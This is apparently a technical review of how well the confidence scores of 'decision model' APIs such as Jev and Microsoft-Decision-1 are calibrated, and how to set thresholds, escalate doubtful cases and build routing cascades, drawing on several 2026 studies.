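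A buyer also can't infer the cost from the price per token. GLiDE costs $0.04 per million input tokens, only a third more than Drex Max, but users pay for the whole document again with every question, so Artificial Analysis measured a cost almost eight times that of Drex Max. Delay also depends on the server's location. Benchmark Heaven sent requests to Jev from Germany and measured a typical response time of 0.65 seconds. This is above Almeida's range for tests run mostly from the American West Coast, where TypeSafe's service is based. Twenty consecutive decisions at that speed take 13 seconds. A program that repeats the same requests can store the answers, which reduced Jev's median speed advantage to less than a millisecond in one of the reviewed studies.

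The benefit of a ready-made interface is harder to measure. A team could take an open model, read its label probabilities, fit a temperature and run its own server. SemIf's developer did the first of these steps. Many companies would rather send a request and pay a fraction of a cent. Because Microsoft adopted Jev's format, a developer can move a request from one service to the other by changing the address, the login details and the model name. But Jev's replies include a confidence field that PyTorchKR did not find in Microsoft's documentation, so a program that uses this field for its threshold needs new code before it can switch to Microsoft's service.

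## Whether the probabilities hold across datasets and wordings

A program that acts on answers above 0.967 needs that number to mean the same thing across all kinds of cases and wordings. Researchers have tested this mostly on Jev, though two teams have also tested Microsoft-Decision-1.

### Jev on 37 datasets

In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) converted 37 public datasets into Jev's question types, with material ranging from film reviews to legal clauses and attacks on chatbots. They wrote one question template per dataset, tried it on 20 examples and froze it. The 346,009 requests cost less than 10 dollars. They also gave the same requests to two open-weight LLMs and recorded the probabilities of the answer labels.

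On choice questions, Jev was well calibrated overall, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.028 over 279,925 answers from 22 datasets. But three large datasets supplied 63% of those answers, and the unweighted average ECE across datasets is 0.061. Jev was overconfident on 20 of the 22, and its calibration was worst where its accuracy was low. On short texts labelled with emotions, it got 58.5% right and had an ECE of 0.279. This is a problem for anyone using a threshold to catch doubtful answers, since catching them matters most where the model is often wrong.

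Ordinary LLMs can also have good average calibration. Across the 33 datasets with choice or yes/no questions, Jev had an average ECE of 0.074, and Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary LLM, had one of 0.075. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.053 for Jev on a different collection of 36 datasets.

On yes/no questions, however, many of Jev's probabilities fell on the wrong side of 0.5, the obvious threshold, even though it ranked the cases well. One dataset contains 116 messages, some of them prompt injections, which are texts that try to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. Jev's AUROC there was 0.982, so it nearly always scored an attack above a harmless message, but a threshold of 0.5 caught only half of the attacks.

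When one request asked many yes/no questions about the same text, the error went the other way. The average probability of yes was 0.209, but yes was correct only 4.1% of the time. Across 28 questions, each about a different emotion, probabilities at that average would add up to about six emotions per text, when the correct number would be about one. Jev answers each question in isolation, so it can't take into account that a text rarely expresses more than one or two emotions.

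Deußer and colleagues then used 1,000 labelled examples to choose a separate threshold for each question. For unfair clauses in terms of service, this raised the F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, from 0.50 to 0.75. For void clauses in German consumer contracts, F1 stayed at 0.20. Jev's AUROC on those clauses was only 0.784, and changing the threshold cannot improve how well its scores separate void clauses from valid ones.

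Results on public datasets may also make the model look better than it is. On MMLU, a well-known collection of exam questions, Jev got 94.3% right in subjects that require calculation and 91.3% in the others. Yet TypeSafe itself lists arithmetic among Jev's weaknesses, and both open models did worse in the calculation subjects. Deußer and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that Jev's training data included MMLU questions, though they can't confirm this without seeing the data. If it did, Jev's calibration on those questions is a poor guide to its calibration on new ones.

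### Questions that are logically linked

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, compared Jev's answers to related questions with each other. They used 160 items, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applies. In 100 of them, the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The other 60 concerned the conclusions of medical studies. For each label X, they asked Jev whether the label is X, whether it is not X, and whether it is one of the other two. They also asked once per item which label applies. Unlike calibration, which compares probabilities with outcomes one question at a time, this test needs no correct answers, because the probabilities of "X" and "not X" must add up to 1 whatever the truth is.

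The sum of Jev's probabilities for a statement and its negation differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, and by more than 0.1 in 19% of the 480 pairs. In 32 pairs, both probabilities fell on the same side of 0.5, so a program with that threshold would accept both statements or reject both. Random variation between runs explains only about a fifth of the average gap. Qwen3.8-27B did much worse, with an average gap of 0.293 when the researchers read its label probabilities and 0.122 when it wrote a probability as text.

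Jev also tends to give too high a probability to statements of the form "the label is X." Its probabilities for the three such statements average 0.380 instead of one third, so they add up to 1.14 on average instead of 1. Its probabilities for "not X" are close to the two thirds they should average. TypeSafe warns in its documentation that probabilities from separately asked questions need not add up correctly.

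A well-calibrated model can still produce these conflicts. Suppose a help desk asks a model two yes/no questions about each of 300 tickets: "Is it about billing?" and "Is it about billing or the account?" The model returns the probabilities in the second and third columns, and staff later determine what each ticket was about.

| Tickets | "Billing?" | "Billing or account?" | Really billing | Really account | Really technical |
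|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 20 | 30 | 50 |

The model's probabilities are perfectly calibrated on both questions. Of the 200 tickets given 0.70 for billing, 140 (70%) are about billing. Of the 200 tickets given 0.60 for billing or account, 120 (60%) are about one or the other, 70 in the first row and 50 in the third. The remaining values, 0.20 and 0.90, match as well. Yet for every ticket in the first row, the model rates "billing" as more likely than "billing or account", which is impossible because every billing ticket also counts as "billing or account".

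If the help desk's program uses a threshold of 0.65 for both questions, their order decides where the first hundred tickets go. If the program first checks whether a ticket is about billing or the account, these tickets fail and go to the technical team, where 70 of them don't belong. If it first checks whether a ticket is about billing, they pass and go to the billing team, where 40 don't belong. If separate parts of the workflow use the two answers, an agent may open a refund case on a ticket that is waiting in the technical queue. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026) addresses the same conflict in decision models that read images.

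*JevBench* (Feng, 2026), which is unrelated to Benchmark Heaven's benchmark of the same name, tested 50 rules of this kind on 21 openly released models. A model passes a test if its probabilities come within 0.05 of what the rule requires. Overall scores ranged from 56.5 to 83.9 out of 100, and no model scored above 32.5 on the rules about negation. When Feng built the negation from a template, for example by asking whether answering yes to the original question would be false, the two probabilities added up correctly in only 7% of cases.

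However, a model can be consistent without being good. A reference program that ignores the text and divides the probability evenly scored 89.4 for consistency, higher than any real model. Testing accuracy can't replace testing consistency, because among the 14 models built like ordinary LLMs, accuracy varied by only seven percentage points while consistency varied by almost twenty.

### Several correct options, or none better than the rest

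The probabilities in a choice question must add up to 1, so two correct options must split that total. An even split would give each 0.5. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) examines how Jev, Liquid AI's d1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions divide the probability. One question asks which tennis player is older, Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin, and the model must choose every passage that supports the answer. The answer requires both birth dates, which are in separate passages. Jev gave Rubin's passage 0.93 and Sharapova's 0.07.

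In Munot's test, each request needed two software tools, and Jev's probabilities for the two differed by 74 percentage points on average. Jev ranked both correct tools above all the wrong ones in 73% of the lists, but in half of those lists one correct tool got less than 0.10, the even share in a list of ten. An agent that loads only the tools above a threshold of 0.10 would then lack one it needs. TypeSafe's documentation uses a threshold of 0.25 in an example with several correct options. Across Munot's lists of ten, the best thresholds were between 0.02 and 0.08, and even the best one selected exactly the right tools in 57% of Jev's lists. Asking a separate yes/no question about each tool lowered that share to 31%.

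The two passages or tools may differ in relevance, which could justify some of the gap. To rule this out, Munot offered the models five copies of one correct option that differed only in position and a random identifier. Each copy should have received a probability of 0.20. The average gap between the highest and lowest copy was 17 to 26 points for Jev, depending on the dataset, and 37 to 79 points for the other two models, which chose the first copy in 76% to 98% of their answers.

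Questions about pure chance show the same unevenness. According to Munot, Liu (2026) found that Jev gives unequal probabilities to the six faces of a fair die. *Bongard* (2026), a paper on a competing model, reports that Jev gives heads a probability of 0.80 on a coin flip. The paper measures distance from an even split with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for an even split and about 0.2 for an 80/20 coin. Jev averaged 0.769 over 18 questions about chance, so some of its answers must have been much further from even than its coin flip. The competing model, Bongard, averaged 0.0009 in this comparison, which its own developers ran. A program that escalates only answers below 0.75 would act on Jev's coin flip as if the text contained evidence for heads.

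### Names, order and irrelevant details

Reordering the options changes Jev's accuracy little on ordinary benchmarks. When Deußer and colleagues moved every answer to a different letter in MMLU's calculation questions, Jev's accuracy stayed at 94.3%. In Munot's lists with one correct tool, accuracy changed by at most four points when that tool moved between the first and tenth positions. But order can have a large effect on particular questions even when average accuracy barely changes. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, asked Jev to choose between two equally expensive programmes, one that eliminates a small risk and one that prevents more harm overall. Jev chose the more effective programme 99.6% of the time when it came second, and 65.6% of the time when it came first.

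The names of options can matter more than their definitions. Sun and colleagues, as described by Tang and Zheng, tested whether open models follow an option's name or its description. With options named "yes" and "no", the names flipped 76.9% of decisions by Laya, which scores a single marker per option, and 19.5% of decisions by a model that averages over the option's full text. Rewording the question can also have a large effect. When Sharma and colleagues restated the same rule in different words, the accuracy of the strongest model in their test moved by 24 points, twice the gap between the open models with four and nine billion parameters.

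The study of the two programmes is part of a larger investigation into whether Jev shows human-like biases. Imperatrice and colleagues collected 41,500 responses, including 25,000 from a pricing task that varied the customer's name, ethnicity and gender. Differences between the groups were small. Jev also solved all nine puzzles designed to provoke a wrong intuitive answer, in each of 500 attempts.

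Jev's probabilities were less stable than its choices. In one experiment, Jev recommended a sentence for a shoplifter after reading the total of two dice. It recommended 6.34 months after a total of 2 and 6.81 months after a total of 12. Legal professionals showed the same bias more strongly in the original experiment. Raising the total from 3 to 9 added 2.53 months to their sentences, compared with 0.30 months to Jev's.

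Describing the same outcomes as losses instead of gains had a larger effect. In the classic version of the task, the loss wording raised the probability of the risky option by 34 percentage points on average, and the safe option's probability fell from about 0.95 to about 0.6. Jev still chose the safe option in 97% of responses, so a program that takes the top answer would almost never behave differently. A program with a threshold of 0.90, however, would act under the gain wording and call a person under the loss wording. In a rewritten version of the task, the loss wording lowered the risky option's probability by 11 points.

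The most serious failure concerned the rule that two things together can't be more likely than one of them alone. A well-known psychological test asks whether a person is more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have it and also belong to an activist group. Jev answered the original version correctly all 500 times but a rewritten version wrongly all 500 times, giving the wrong answer a probability of about 0.97, enough to clear a threshold of 0.967. In 15,000 further responses to 30 such tasks, Jev broke the rule 54% of the time.

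### Identical requests

Running a model again on exactly the same input can change its label or probability. Tang and Zheng cite one study in which 4 of 510 labels changed on a second run, and another in which at most 1.33% of decisions changed. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) sent 1,273 exam questions to 13 decision models three times each. Jev's probability for its chosen answer was identical in all three runs for only 45% of the questions, but the average change between two runs was small, about 0.014.

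Such a change affects a program's decision only when the score is near a threshold. Freyer and colleagues give the example of an answer that scores 0.89 in one run and 0.91 in another, so a program with a threshold of 0.90 sends it to review the first time and accepts it the second. Unless the program stored the number it acted on, an auditor may not be able to recover it by repeating the request. The variation is avoidable, since OpenAI's model and three open models returned identical probabilities every time.

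### Tests of Microsoft's model

The medical study also covered Microsoft-Decision-1, as did *MMDM* (Shen, Zong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 5,448 questions. The benchmark's developers wrote new questions and reworked existing ones to reduce the advantage of models that have seen public datasets. In 703 of the questions, the text gives enough information to calculate the correct probabilities. For example, one question describes nine records, one of which lacks a stamp. If someone draws three, the chance of drawing the unstamped record is one third, which determines the correct probability for each possible score.

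| Test | Jev | Microsoft-Decision-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions answered correctly | 88.3% | 79.6% |
| Share of medical answers at 0.90 or above | 69% | 55% |
| Errors among those answers | 1.7% | 5.2% |
| Same medical answer in all three runs | 98.1% | 96.4% |
| Squared error when the text fixes the chances (even split: 0.205) | 0.110 | 0.280 |
| All valid options ranked above all others | 22.1% | 22.0% |

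At the same threshold of 0.90, Microsoft's model would decide fewer medical questions automatically than Jev and make three times as many errors per hundred decisions. The error rate of 5.2% does not by itself prove overconfidence, since a calibrated model may be wrong in up to 10% of the answers it scores at 0.90 or above. Shen and colleagues provide more direct evidence from a comparison of five models' calibration on 3,537 questions. Microsoft-Decision-1 had the largest calibration error and was overconfident over much of the range from moderate to high probabilities.

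The result on known chances is worse. Microsoft's model came closer than Jev on the nine records, giving 0.191 to an outcome with a one-in-three chance, while Jev gave it 0.590. Over all 703 questions, however, the probabilities from Microsoft's model were further from the truth than an even split would have been. Most of these questions ask for a score on a scale, so developers who use the separate probabilities behind an expected level have particular reason for caution.

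Both tests used the first version of Microsoft's model, so they do not show whether version 1.1 is better calibrated, as Microsoft reports. A larger gap is that the consistency studies did not test Microsoft's model at all. Li and colleagues and Imperatrice and colleagues tested Jev, Feng tested only openly released models, and Munot also left Microsoft's model out. These studies therefore provide no evidence on whether the model's probabilities for "X" and "not X" sum to 1, how it treats identical options, or how much an irrelevant detail changes its probabilities.

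### What recalibration and fixed wording can repair

A developer can avoid some of these problems. Software sends the same question in the same words and order each time, so rewording matters mainly when someone edits the template. The separate thresholds that Deußer and colleagues fitted show how much labelled examples can help.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AnyJev Technical Report*, used eleven ordinary open LLMs as decision models and corrected their probabilities. On a task with 20 newsgroup topics, reversing the list of options changed 33% of the answers. They then ran each question 20 times, so that every option appeared in every position, and averaged the log probabilities. This reduced the share of answers changed by reversal to 18% and raised accuracy from 61% to 67%. A temperature fitted on labelled examples reduced the calibration error from 0.285 to 0.099. *Cross-Primitive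 Consistency in Jev* (2026) proposes a correction that makes Jev's answers to different question types more consistent without retraining the model.

Some of these repairs work on one question at a time, and others reduce a conflict without removing it. In the 300-ticket example, both questions are already calibrated, so recalibration has nothing to correct. Temperature scaling also can't resolve a contradiction between the probabilities of a statement and its negation. If "X" and "not X" both get 0.6, their sum stays above 1 at every temperature.

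The safer design is to ask a single choice question and add the probabilities in code. If the model returns 0.60 for billing, 0.10 for account and 0.30 for technical, then "billing or account" is 0.70 and can never be less likely than billing alone. This works only if exactly one option applies to each ticket. When several can be correct, as with an agent's tools, the developer gets the uneven shares that Munot measured.

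Fixed wording also repeats any error that comes with it, as in the rewritten occupation question, which Jev got wrong every time. The template controls only the question. Customers write the tickets, so it can't control whether a ticket contains irrelevant numbers or whether it describes a loss or a missed gain.

A correction fits only the question and model version on which the developer measured it. Sharma and colleagues found that the same model can be overconfident on one question and underconfident on another, and they recommend recalibrating each question separately. Most of the tests described here used Jev 1.13, but by November Shen and colleagues were testing 1.14. A company that fitted thresholds on 1.13 would need to check them again with newly scored cases.

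## Routing requests and passing on the doubtful ones

A router is the part of a program that sends each request to a team, a tool or another model. When a decision model does the routing, the possible destinations are the options of a choice question. If no destination's probability clears the threshold, the program escalates the request to a stronger model or a person. Snowflake's *Cortex AI Functions*, the documentation of a decision model for company databases, recommends using the probabilities to choose between an automated action, human review and a fallback. Developers still have to find the right threshold using their own requests.

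### Jev on 1,232 bank messages

Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, tested Jev as a router for bank customer service messages. Islam is a data engineer at the company Verne, so the results are a company's own measurement, but the messages come from the public dataset Banking77. Each message has one of 77 intents, or reasons for writing, such as a lost card or a failed transfer. The test cost 9 cents in fees.

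Jev picked the right intent for 79.5% of the messages, with an average confidence of 0.881. It was overconfident mostly in the middle of the scale. For 41% of the messages, Jev returned a confidence of 1.0, and 97.5% of those answers were right. Of the answers with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7, only 44% were right.

Fitting a single temperature on 50 labelled messages cut the typical calibration error on the other messages by about a third, from 0.092 to 0.059. Using 400 labels reduced it only slightly further, to 0.058.

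Jev gave the correct intent a probability of exactly 0 in 6.2% of the messages, which account for three in ten of its errors. If the program shows a reviewer only the intents with a probability above 0, the correct one will be missing for these messages, so the reviewer needs the full list of 77.

Molas (2026) explains in *Jev can't be calibrated* why a vendor can't do this calibration in advance. Calibration depends on the mix of cases as well as on the model, and Jev returns the same probability for the same email whichever company asks. Suppose Jev is calibrated for a company where half of all emails are spam, so 70% of the emails it scores at 0.7 are spam. At another company, only one email in ten is spam, but spam and ordinary mail each look the same as at the first. There, the odds that an email scored at 0.7 is spam fall from 7:3 to 7:27, so only 21% of such emails are spam. Molas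 therefore recommends treating Jev's outputs as scores and recalibrating them on local examples.

### The cost of two thresholds

Islam's figures allow a comparison of two rules. The strict rule acts only on answers scored 1.0. The looser rule aims for 95% accuracy among the answers it accepts, and Islam found that it lets 58 to 60% of messages skip human review. For the looser rule, the table uses the midpoint, 59%, and an assumed accuracy of exactly 95%. Each review costs 2 dollars, as in the help-desk example.

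| Rule, per 1,000 messages | Decided automatically | Wrong | Total cost if an error costs $60 | Total cost if an error costs $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides everything | 0 | 0 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Act only at 1.0 | 410 | 10 | $1,795 | $1,283 |
| Aim for 95% right | 590 | 30 | $2,590 | $1,115 |
| Act on every answer | 1,000 | 205 | $12,300 | $2,050 |

If an error costs 60 dollars, the looser rule is worse than no automation. It decides 180 more messages than the strict rule and gets about 19 of them wrong, an error rate of nearly 11%. This rate is hard to see from the 95% target because the target is an average, which the very reliable answers at 1.0 raise. Reviewing the extra 180 messages would cost 360 dollars, so the looser rule is cheaper than the strict one only if an error costs less than about 19 dollars.

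### Trained classifiers and language models on the same requests

A bank could also route its messages with a different kind of model. Rafe and Das (2026) compared the alternatives in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*. They focused on what they call automated decision gates, points where a program requests a choice from a few options and acts on it without human involvement. They tested Jev, seven open-weight decision models and four open LLMs. They also trained conventional classifiers, small models that learn a fixed list of categories from labelled examples. They did not test Microsoft's model.

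The main routing task, CLINC-150, has 600 requests to a virtual assistant, each with one of 150 intents, and 200 requests that fit none of them. A second task has 2,000 decisions in invented cases from customer service, invoice processing, security incidents and the monitoring of AI agents. Its labels come from another AI model, so accuracy on this task means agreement with that model. The model's answers match its own earlier ones only 73.5% of the time. Rafe and Das also used four social-science tasks, a set of Reddit comments labelled with emotions, and 616 messages from Banking77.

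| Model | Workflow decisions | 150 assistant intents | 77 bank intents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 73.2% | 91.3% | 82.1% |
| Kev-9B, an open decision model | 71.2% | 85.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B, an open LLM | 74.1% | 94.2% | 82.1% |
| Logistic regression, trained on each task | 70.2% | 94.8% | 93.7% |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, trained on each task | 79.3% | 95.3% | 95.0% |

Jev's result on the bank messages is close to Islam's 79.5%, which makes the company's figures more credible. But both trained classifiers did far better. DeBERTa-v3-large, which has fewer than half a billion parameters, made 5 errors per hundred messages, compared with Jev's 18. Many bank intents are similar, and labelled examples probably show more clearly than a short description how the bank separates them.

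Rafe and Das therefore base the choice of model first on whether labels are available. If the list of options is stable and labelled requests exist, a trained classifier is usually the most accurate choice, and it can be very cheap. DeBERTa takes 58 milliseconds per request on a graphics processor that rents for an assumed $0.48 an hour, which comes to less than a cent per thousand requests if the processor is always busy. A decision model or an LLM makes sense when there are no labels, or when the options change faster than anyone can retrain a classifier. Fifty labels are enough to fit a temperature, but too few to include even one example of each of 77 intents.

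Without labels, the best LLM matched or beat Jev on accuracy. On the assistant requests, Gemma-4-31B led by a statistically significant 2.8 points, but a thousand requests cost 29 cents with Gemma and 11 cents with Jev. How a program reads an LLM's answer can matter more than which LLM it uses. Qwen3.6-27B got only 68.3% of the assistant requests right when it wrote out its answer, largely because many replies named the options in the wrong format. It got 91.2% right when the researchers instead read the probabilities it assigned to the option labels.

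On the social-science tasks, confidence was of little use for any model not trained on them. When Rafe and Das accepted only the 10% of answers with the highest confidence, at least 20% of the accepted answers were wrong for every decision model. Before relying on a confidence threshold for a task, a developer has to measure whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones on that task.

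### Long lists of destinations

A router may have many more destinations than a typical test question has options. On the same 600 assistant requests, Jev's accuracy fell from 99.0% with 5 intents to choose from to 95.7% with 50 and 91.3% with 150. Longer lists also cost more because every request contains the whole list. At Jev's price, 11 cents per thousand requests corresponds to about 2,600 tokens per request, most of which describe options.

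Asking two shorter questions instead, first for one of 10 broad domains and then for one of the 15 intents within it, made Jev much less accurate, at 67.3%. The final answer can be right only if the first one is, and Jev picked the right domain only 70.3% of the time. Broad domains are harder to choose between than specific intents because more than one domain could cover the same request.

Splitting the list of options helps when a model can't read all of it. The English version of Laya scored 85.2% with 20 options but only 2.0% with 50. The longer list exceeded Laya's space for options, so its software removed every description and left only the neutral identifiers the researchers had assigned. A developer who adds destinations one by one could exceed this limit without getting an error message.

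A model's confidence can become poorly calibrated even when its answers remain good. Kev-9B has a built-in temperature of 2.30, fitted on questions with few options. With 150 options, that temperature raised its calibration error from 0.051 to 0.377. Rafe and Das therefore recommend fitting a new temperature whenever the task or the number of options changes, and only then choosing the threshold.

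They also recommend giving options neutral names such as "o1" and putting the whole meaning in the descriptions. When they attached "yes" and "no" to the opposite descriptions, half of Jev's answers to yes/no workflow questions flipped. With digits or random letters as names, fewer than 3 in 100 flipped.

### A threshold with a guarantee

The usual way to choose a threshold is to lower it on a set of labelled cases until the error rate among the accepted answers reaches a limit. Rafe and Das did this with a limit of 5% and then applied the threshold to other cases. Jev automatically handled 93% of the assistant requests that fit an intent, with an error rate of 4.9%. It handled only 17% of the workflow decisions this way, with an error rate of 5.8%.

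Such a threshold comes with no assurance. If exactly 5% of the accepted answers were wrong in the labelled sample, the true rate is about as likely to be above 5% as below it. Trying many thresholds makes the problem worse, since one of them may look good by luck. *Learn-then-Test*, a statistical method that Rafe and Das applied to the same models, corrects for both:

1. Set the highest acceptable error rate, here 5%, and the required certainty, here 90%.
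2. Write down a list of candidate thresholds before looking at the labelled cases. Rafe and Das used 50.
3. For each candidate, count the labelled cases that it would accept and the errors among them. Then calculate the probability of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were 5%.
4. Let a candidate pass only if this probability is at most 0.2%. That is the permitted 10% chance of a mistake divided by the 50 candidates, an adjustment known as the Bonferroni correction.
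5. Use the lowest threshold that passes, and don't adjust it afterwards.

For a candidate that accepts n cases with k errors, the condition in steps 3 and 4 is

```
Σ_{i=0..k}  C(n, i) × 0.05^i × 0.95^(n−i)  ≤  0.10 / 50  =  0.002
```

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n. If a candidate accepts 400 labelled cases, an error rate of 5% would mean 20 errors, but the candidate passes only with 8 or fewer. A developer who had committed to a single threshold in advance could divide by 1 instead of 50 and allow 14. A candidate that accepts fewer than 122 cases can't pass even with no errors at all.

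With this method, Jev could decide only 317 of the 600 assistant requests (52.8%) automatically. About 3 of those answers (0.9%) were wrong, so the method was much stricter in practice than its 5% limit. On the workflow decisions, Jev could decide 8.3% automatically, and most of the other models had no passing threshold. Gemma's option probabilities failed on both tasks because nearly all of them were close to 1, so no threshold could separate safe answers from doubtful ones.

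The stricter threshold needed for the guarantee sends about 400 more requests per thousand to a person than the ordinary threshold and prevents about 41 errors. At 2 dollars per review, the extra reviews save money if an error costs more than about 20 dollars. At 60 dollars per error, the stricter threshold would be cheaper even for a company that doesn't want a guarantee, because a 5% error rate is too high at those costs.

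The 90% refers to how often the procedure works. If many developers each followed it with their own labelled sample, at least nine in ten would get a threshold whose true error rate is 5% or lower. This holds only while new requests are of the same kinds, in the same proportions, as the labelled ones. The 5% limit applies to all accepted answers together, so one group of customers could still get most of the errors.

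A related method, conformal prediction, can give a guarantee for each group. It returns a set of options that contains the right one with a chosen frequency, and a router can act when the set has only one member. Amazon Web Services describes the steps for financial companies. The developer takes labelled cases, computes one minus the probability the model gave to the correct answer in each, and finds the cutoff that, for example, 95% of the results fall within. To guarantee coverage for each group, the developer sets a separate cutoff for each, so that the set contains the right option as often for high-risk loan applicants as for low-risk ones.

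A 95% guarantee of this kind would be useless on Verne's bank messages. The correct intent had a probability of 0 in 6.2% of cases, so a set that contains the right answer 95% of the time must include options with a probability of 0. Every set would then contain all 77 intents.

### Requests that fit none of the options

If someone asks a bank's assistant for a recipe, the router may still give one of its options a high enough confidence score to send the request there. An error limit measured only on labelled requests that fit an option does not protect against this mistake.

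Rafe and Das measured this with the 200 requests that belong to none of the 150 intents. At the ordinary 5% threshold, Jev routed 31% of them to a team or tool that couldn't help. Its confidence distinguished these requests from valid ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.921, but the threshold had to be low enough to accept 92% of the valid requests, which let many of the others through too.

Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 requests fit no intent. Jev would route 828 of the other 900 and get 39 of those wrong, an error rate of 4.7%. It would also route 31 of the 100 that fit no intent, and all 31 would be errors. Its overall error rate would then be 70 out of 859, or 8.1%, even though it stays within its error limit on every test that uses only valid requests.

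Kev-9B accepted only 1.5% of the unsuitable requests at its own 5% threshold, but it also decided only 61% of the valid ones. A company for which misdirected requests are expensive might prefer Kev-9B to Jev, even though Kev-9B is less accurate.

Adding "out of scope" as a 151st option helps some models. Jev chose it for 58.5% of the unsuitable requests and only 0.3% of the valid ones. Combining this option with a threshold reduced the share of unsuitable requests that Jev routed from 31% to 19.5%, and Jev still decided 92.5% of the valid ones. The wording of the option may matter, since Deußer and colleagues found that Jev chose their version for 77.6% of such requests. Qwen3.6-27B, read through its option probabilities, routed only 3.5% of the unsuitable requests, but it costs more than ten times as much as Jev.

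Other models rarely use the extra option. Cheng and colleagues included "none of the above" in some of their model's training questions, but it chose "out of scope" for only 16.5% of the unsuitable requests. A developer therefore has to test the option with the chosen model. As an alternative, Rafe and Das suggest a second threshold, chosen using examples of unsuitable requests. They also want developers to report, alongside the ordinary error rate, the share of unsuitable requests that get through. Choosing the threshold and measuring this share both require a collection of unsuitable requests, which may differ from those that customers send later.

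A developer can also train a model to say "I don't know." *Banking AI trained to admit uncertainty resolves more customer queries* (2026), a press release from the banking software maker Backbase, announces a peer-reviewed study in which such a model resolved more queries than systems that always answer.

### Two-stage cascades

In a cascade, a cheap model answers first and passes its doubtful cases to a better one. Rafe and Das express its accuracy in a simple identity:

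```
accuracy of cascade = accuracy of first model
                    + share escalated × (second model's accuracy − first model's accuracy,

both on the escalated cases)
```

The benefit of passing a request to a second model depends on how much better that model is on the cases the first one is uncertain about, not on its overall accuracy.

The most successful cascade began with this-that-model-1.0, the small open model by Cheng and colleagues, which on its own got 86.3% of the valid assistant requests right. It escalated a quarter of them to Jev, which was about 25 percentage points more accurate on those requests, and this raised the total to 92.7%. Jev alone reached 91.3%, a difference of 8 requests out of 600, which could be chance.

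The cascade cost 4.8 cents per thousand requests, compared with 11 cents for Jev. When the same small model escalated 30% of requests to Gemma, the cascade matched Gemma's 94.2% accuracy at 37% of its cost. Neither cascade can refuse a request, so both would route out-of-scope requests too.

This result depends on the first model's training. The small model derives from one trained on CLINC-150's training examples, which cover the same intents. Kev-9B was not trained on them, and it escalated 56% of the requests to Jev. That cascade cost 8% more than Jev alone and was no more accurate. On the workflow decisions, even this-that-model-1.0 escalated 94% of the cases, which raised the total cost by 19% because each escalated case incurs the cost of both models.

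The saving is also small in absolute terms, at six cents per thousand requests, or about 600 dollars for ten million. Rafe and Das assumed a graphics processor that is always busy when they calculated the small model's cost. If the processor is busy only a quarter of the time, the first stage costs four times as much, and the cascade costs about the same as Jev alone. Escalation also lengthens the slowest one in twenty responses, from 212 milliseconds with Jev to 320 with the cascade.

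A cascade can save more when its second stage is an expensive model. Rafe and Das cite a study of social-science texts in which Ibrahim and Zaki sent Jev's doubtful cases to a frontier LLM. This cascade kept most of the LLM's accuracy at 56% of its cost. With an open LLM as the second stage and a strict threshold, the cascade cost 13% more than the LLM alone.

### Choosing a model or a tool

Agents also use routers to choose which model or tool should handle a step. Ling and colleagues, whom Rafe and Das cite, analysed 2,170 public software projects that call Jev and found that some use it to select models and tools. *Route every Claude Code message to the right model with Jev* (Diri, 2026) describes a router for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The router uses Jev to choose a Claude model for each message, for a fraction of a cent, so that simple messages don't go to the most expensive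 model.

Unlike a cascade, this kind of router decides before any model has tried the task, so it has to predict whether another model will succeed. Classmethod's *I tried repurposing Nemotron Lightning as a dedicated judge* describes one in a team chat assistant. A small model reads the request and a roughly 11,000-character description of the assistant's environment, then returns a probability that the task will succeed. The router compares this probability with a threshold to choose between a weak and a strong model.

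The threshold depends on what a failed attempt costs. Suppose the weak model costs 1 cent per task and the strong one 10 cents, and the strong one always succeeds. If a failure of the weak model costs nothing except a second attempt by the strong one, trying the weak model first is cheaper whenever its chance of success, p, is above 10%. But if each failure also takes 50 cents' worth of a programmer's time, the condition becomes

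```
1 + (1 − p) × (10 + 50) < 10,   that is,   p > 0.85
```

Checking the calibration of such a router takes more work than labelling tickets, because the developer has to run the weak model on a sample of tasks and judge whether it succeeded. The developer needs a new sample for each new version of the weak model, even if the router stays the same.

Published tests of these choices are small or specialized. The Work IQ comparison, for example, used fewer than 250 questions. Rafe and Das cite Wu and Lim's study of agents, in which accuracy fell as the number of options grew, mainly on decisions about authorization and risk. An agent with many tools could therefore lose accuracy on the choices where errors do the most damage.

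Some requests need more than one destination. In *Routing with Jev, Laya and LangChain4j Agentic, part 2*, Dubois (2026) used Jev in a demonstration car-rental assistant to choose the specialist agent for each customer request. The router worked for clear requests, but it passed each ambiguous one to a single agent, which could handle only part of it. Dubois reformulated the router's questions and added a step that can send a request to several agents. Munot's test of requests that need two tools showed that a threshold on the options' probabilities would not be a reliable alternative.

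According to *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna*, Box tested the API on certificates of insurance and sends the cases with lower confidence to reviewers. The sample of 30 cases is too small to show that the Decisions API, which is faster, is as accurate as the ordinary interface. If it made an additional error in one case out of 20, a sample of 30 would contain none of these errors 21% of the time. The sample is also too small to set a confidence threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted cases to 5% or less with 90% certainty, which requires at least 45 accepted cases.

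## Classifying free text at scale

A company that sorts thousands of comments to learn what its customers complain about needs the totals to be right, whereas a router acts on each answer separately. Pogorelec reports that researchers at Xbox used Microsoft-Decision-1 to sort more than 10,000 pieces of feedback from surveys, the game store Steam and the social network X into predefined themes. According to Microsoft, the results were about as good as those of GPT-6 Sol, which took more than 14 times as long and cost 200 times as much.

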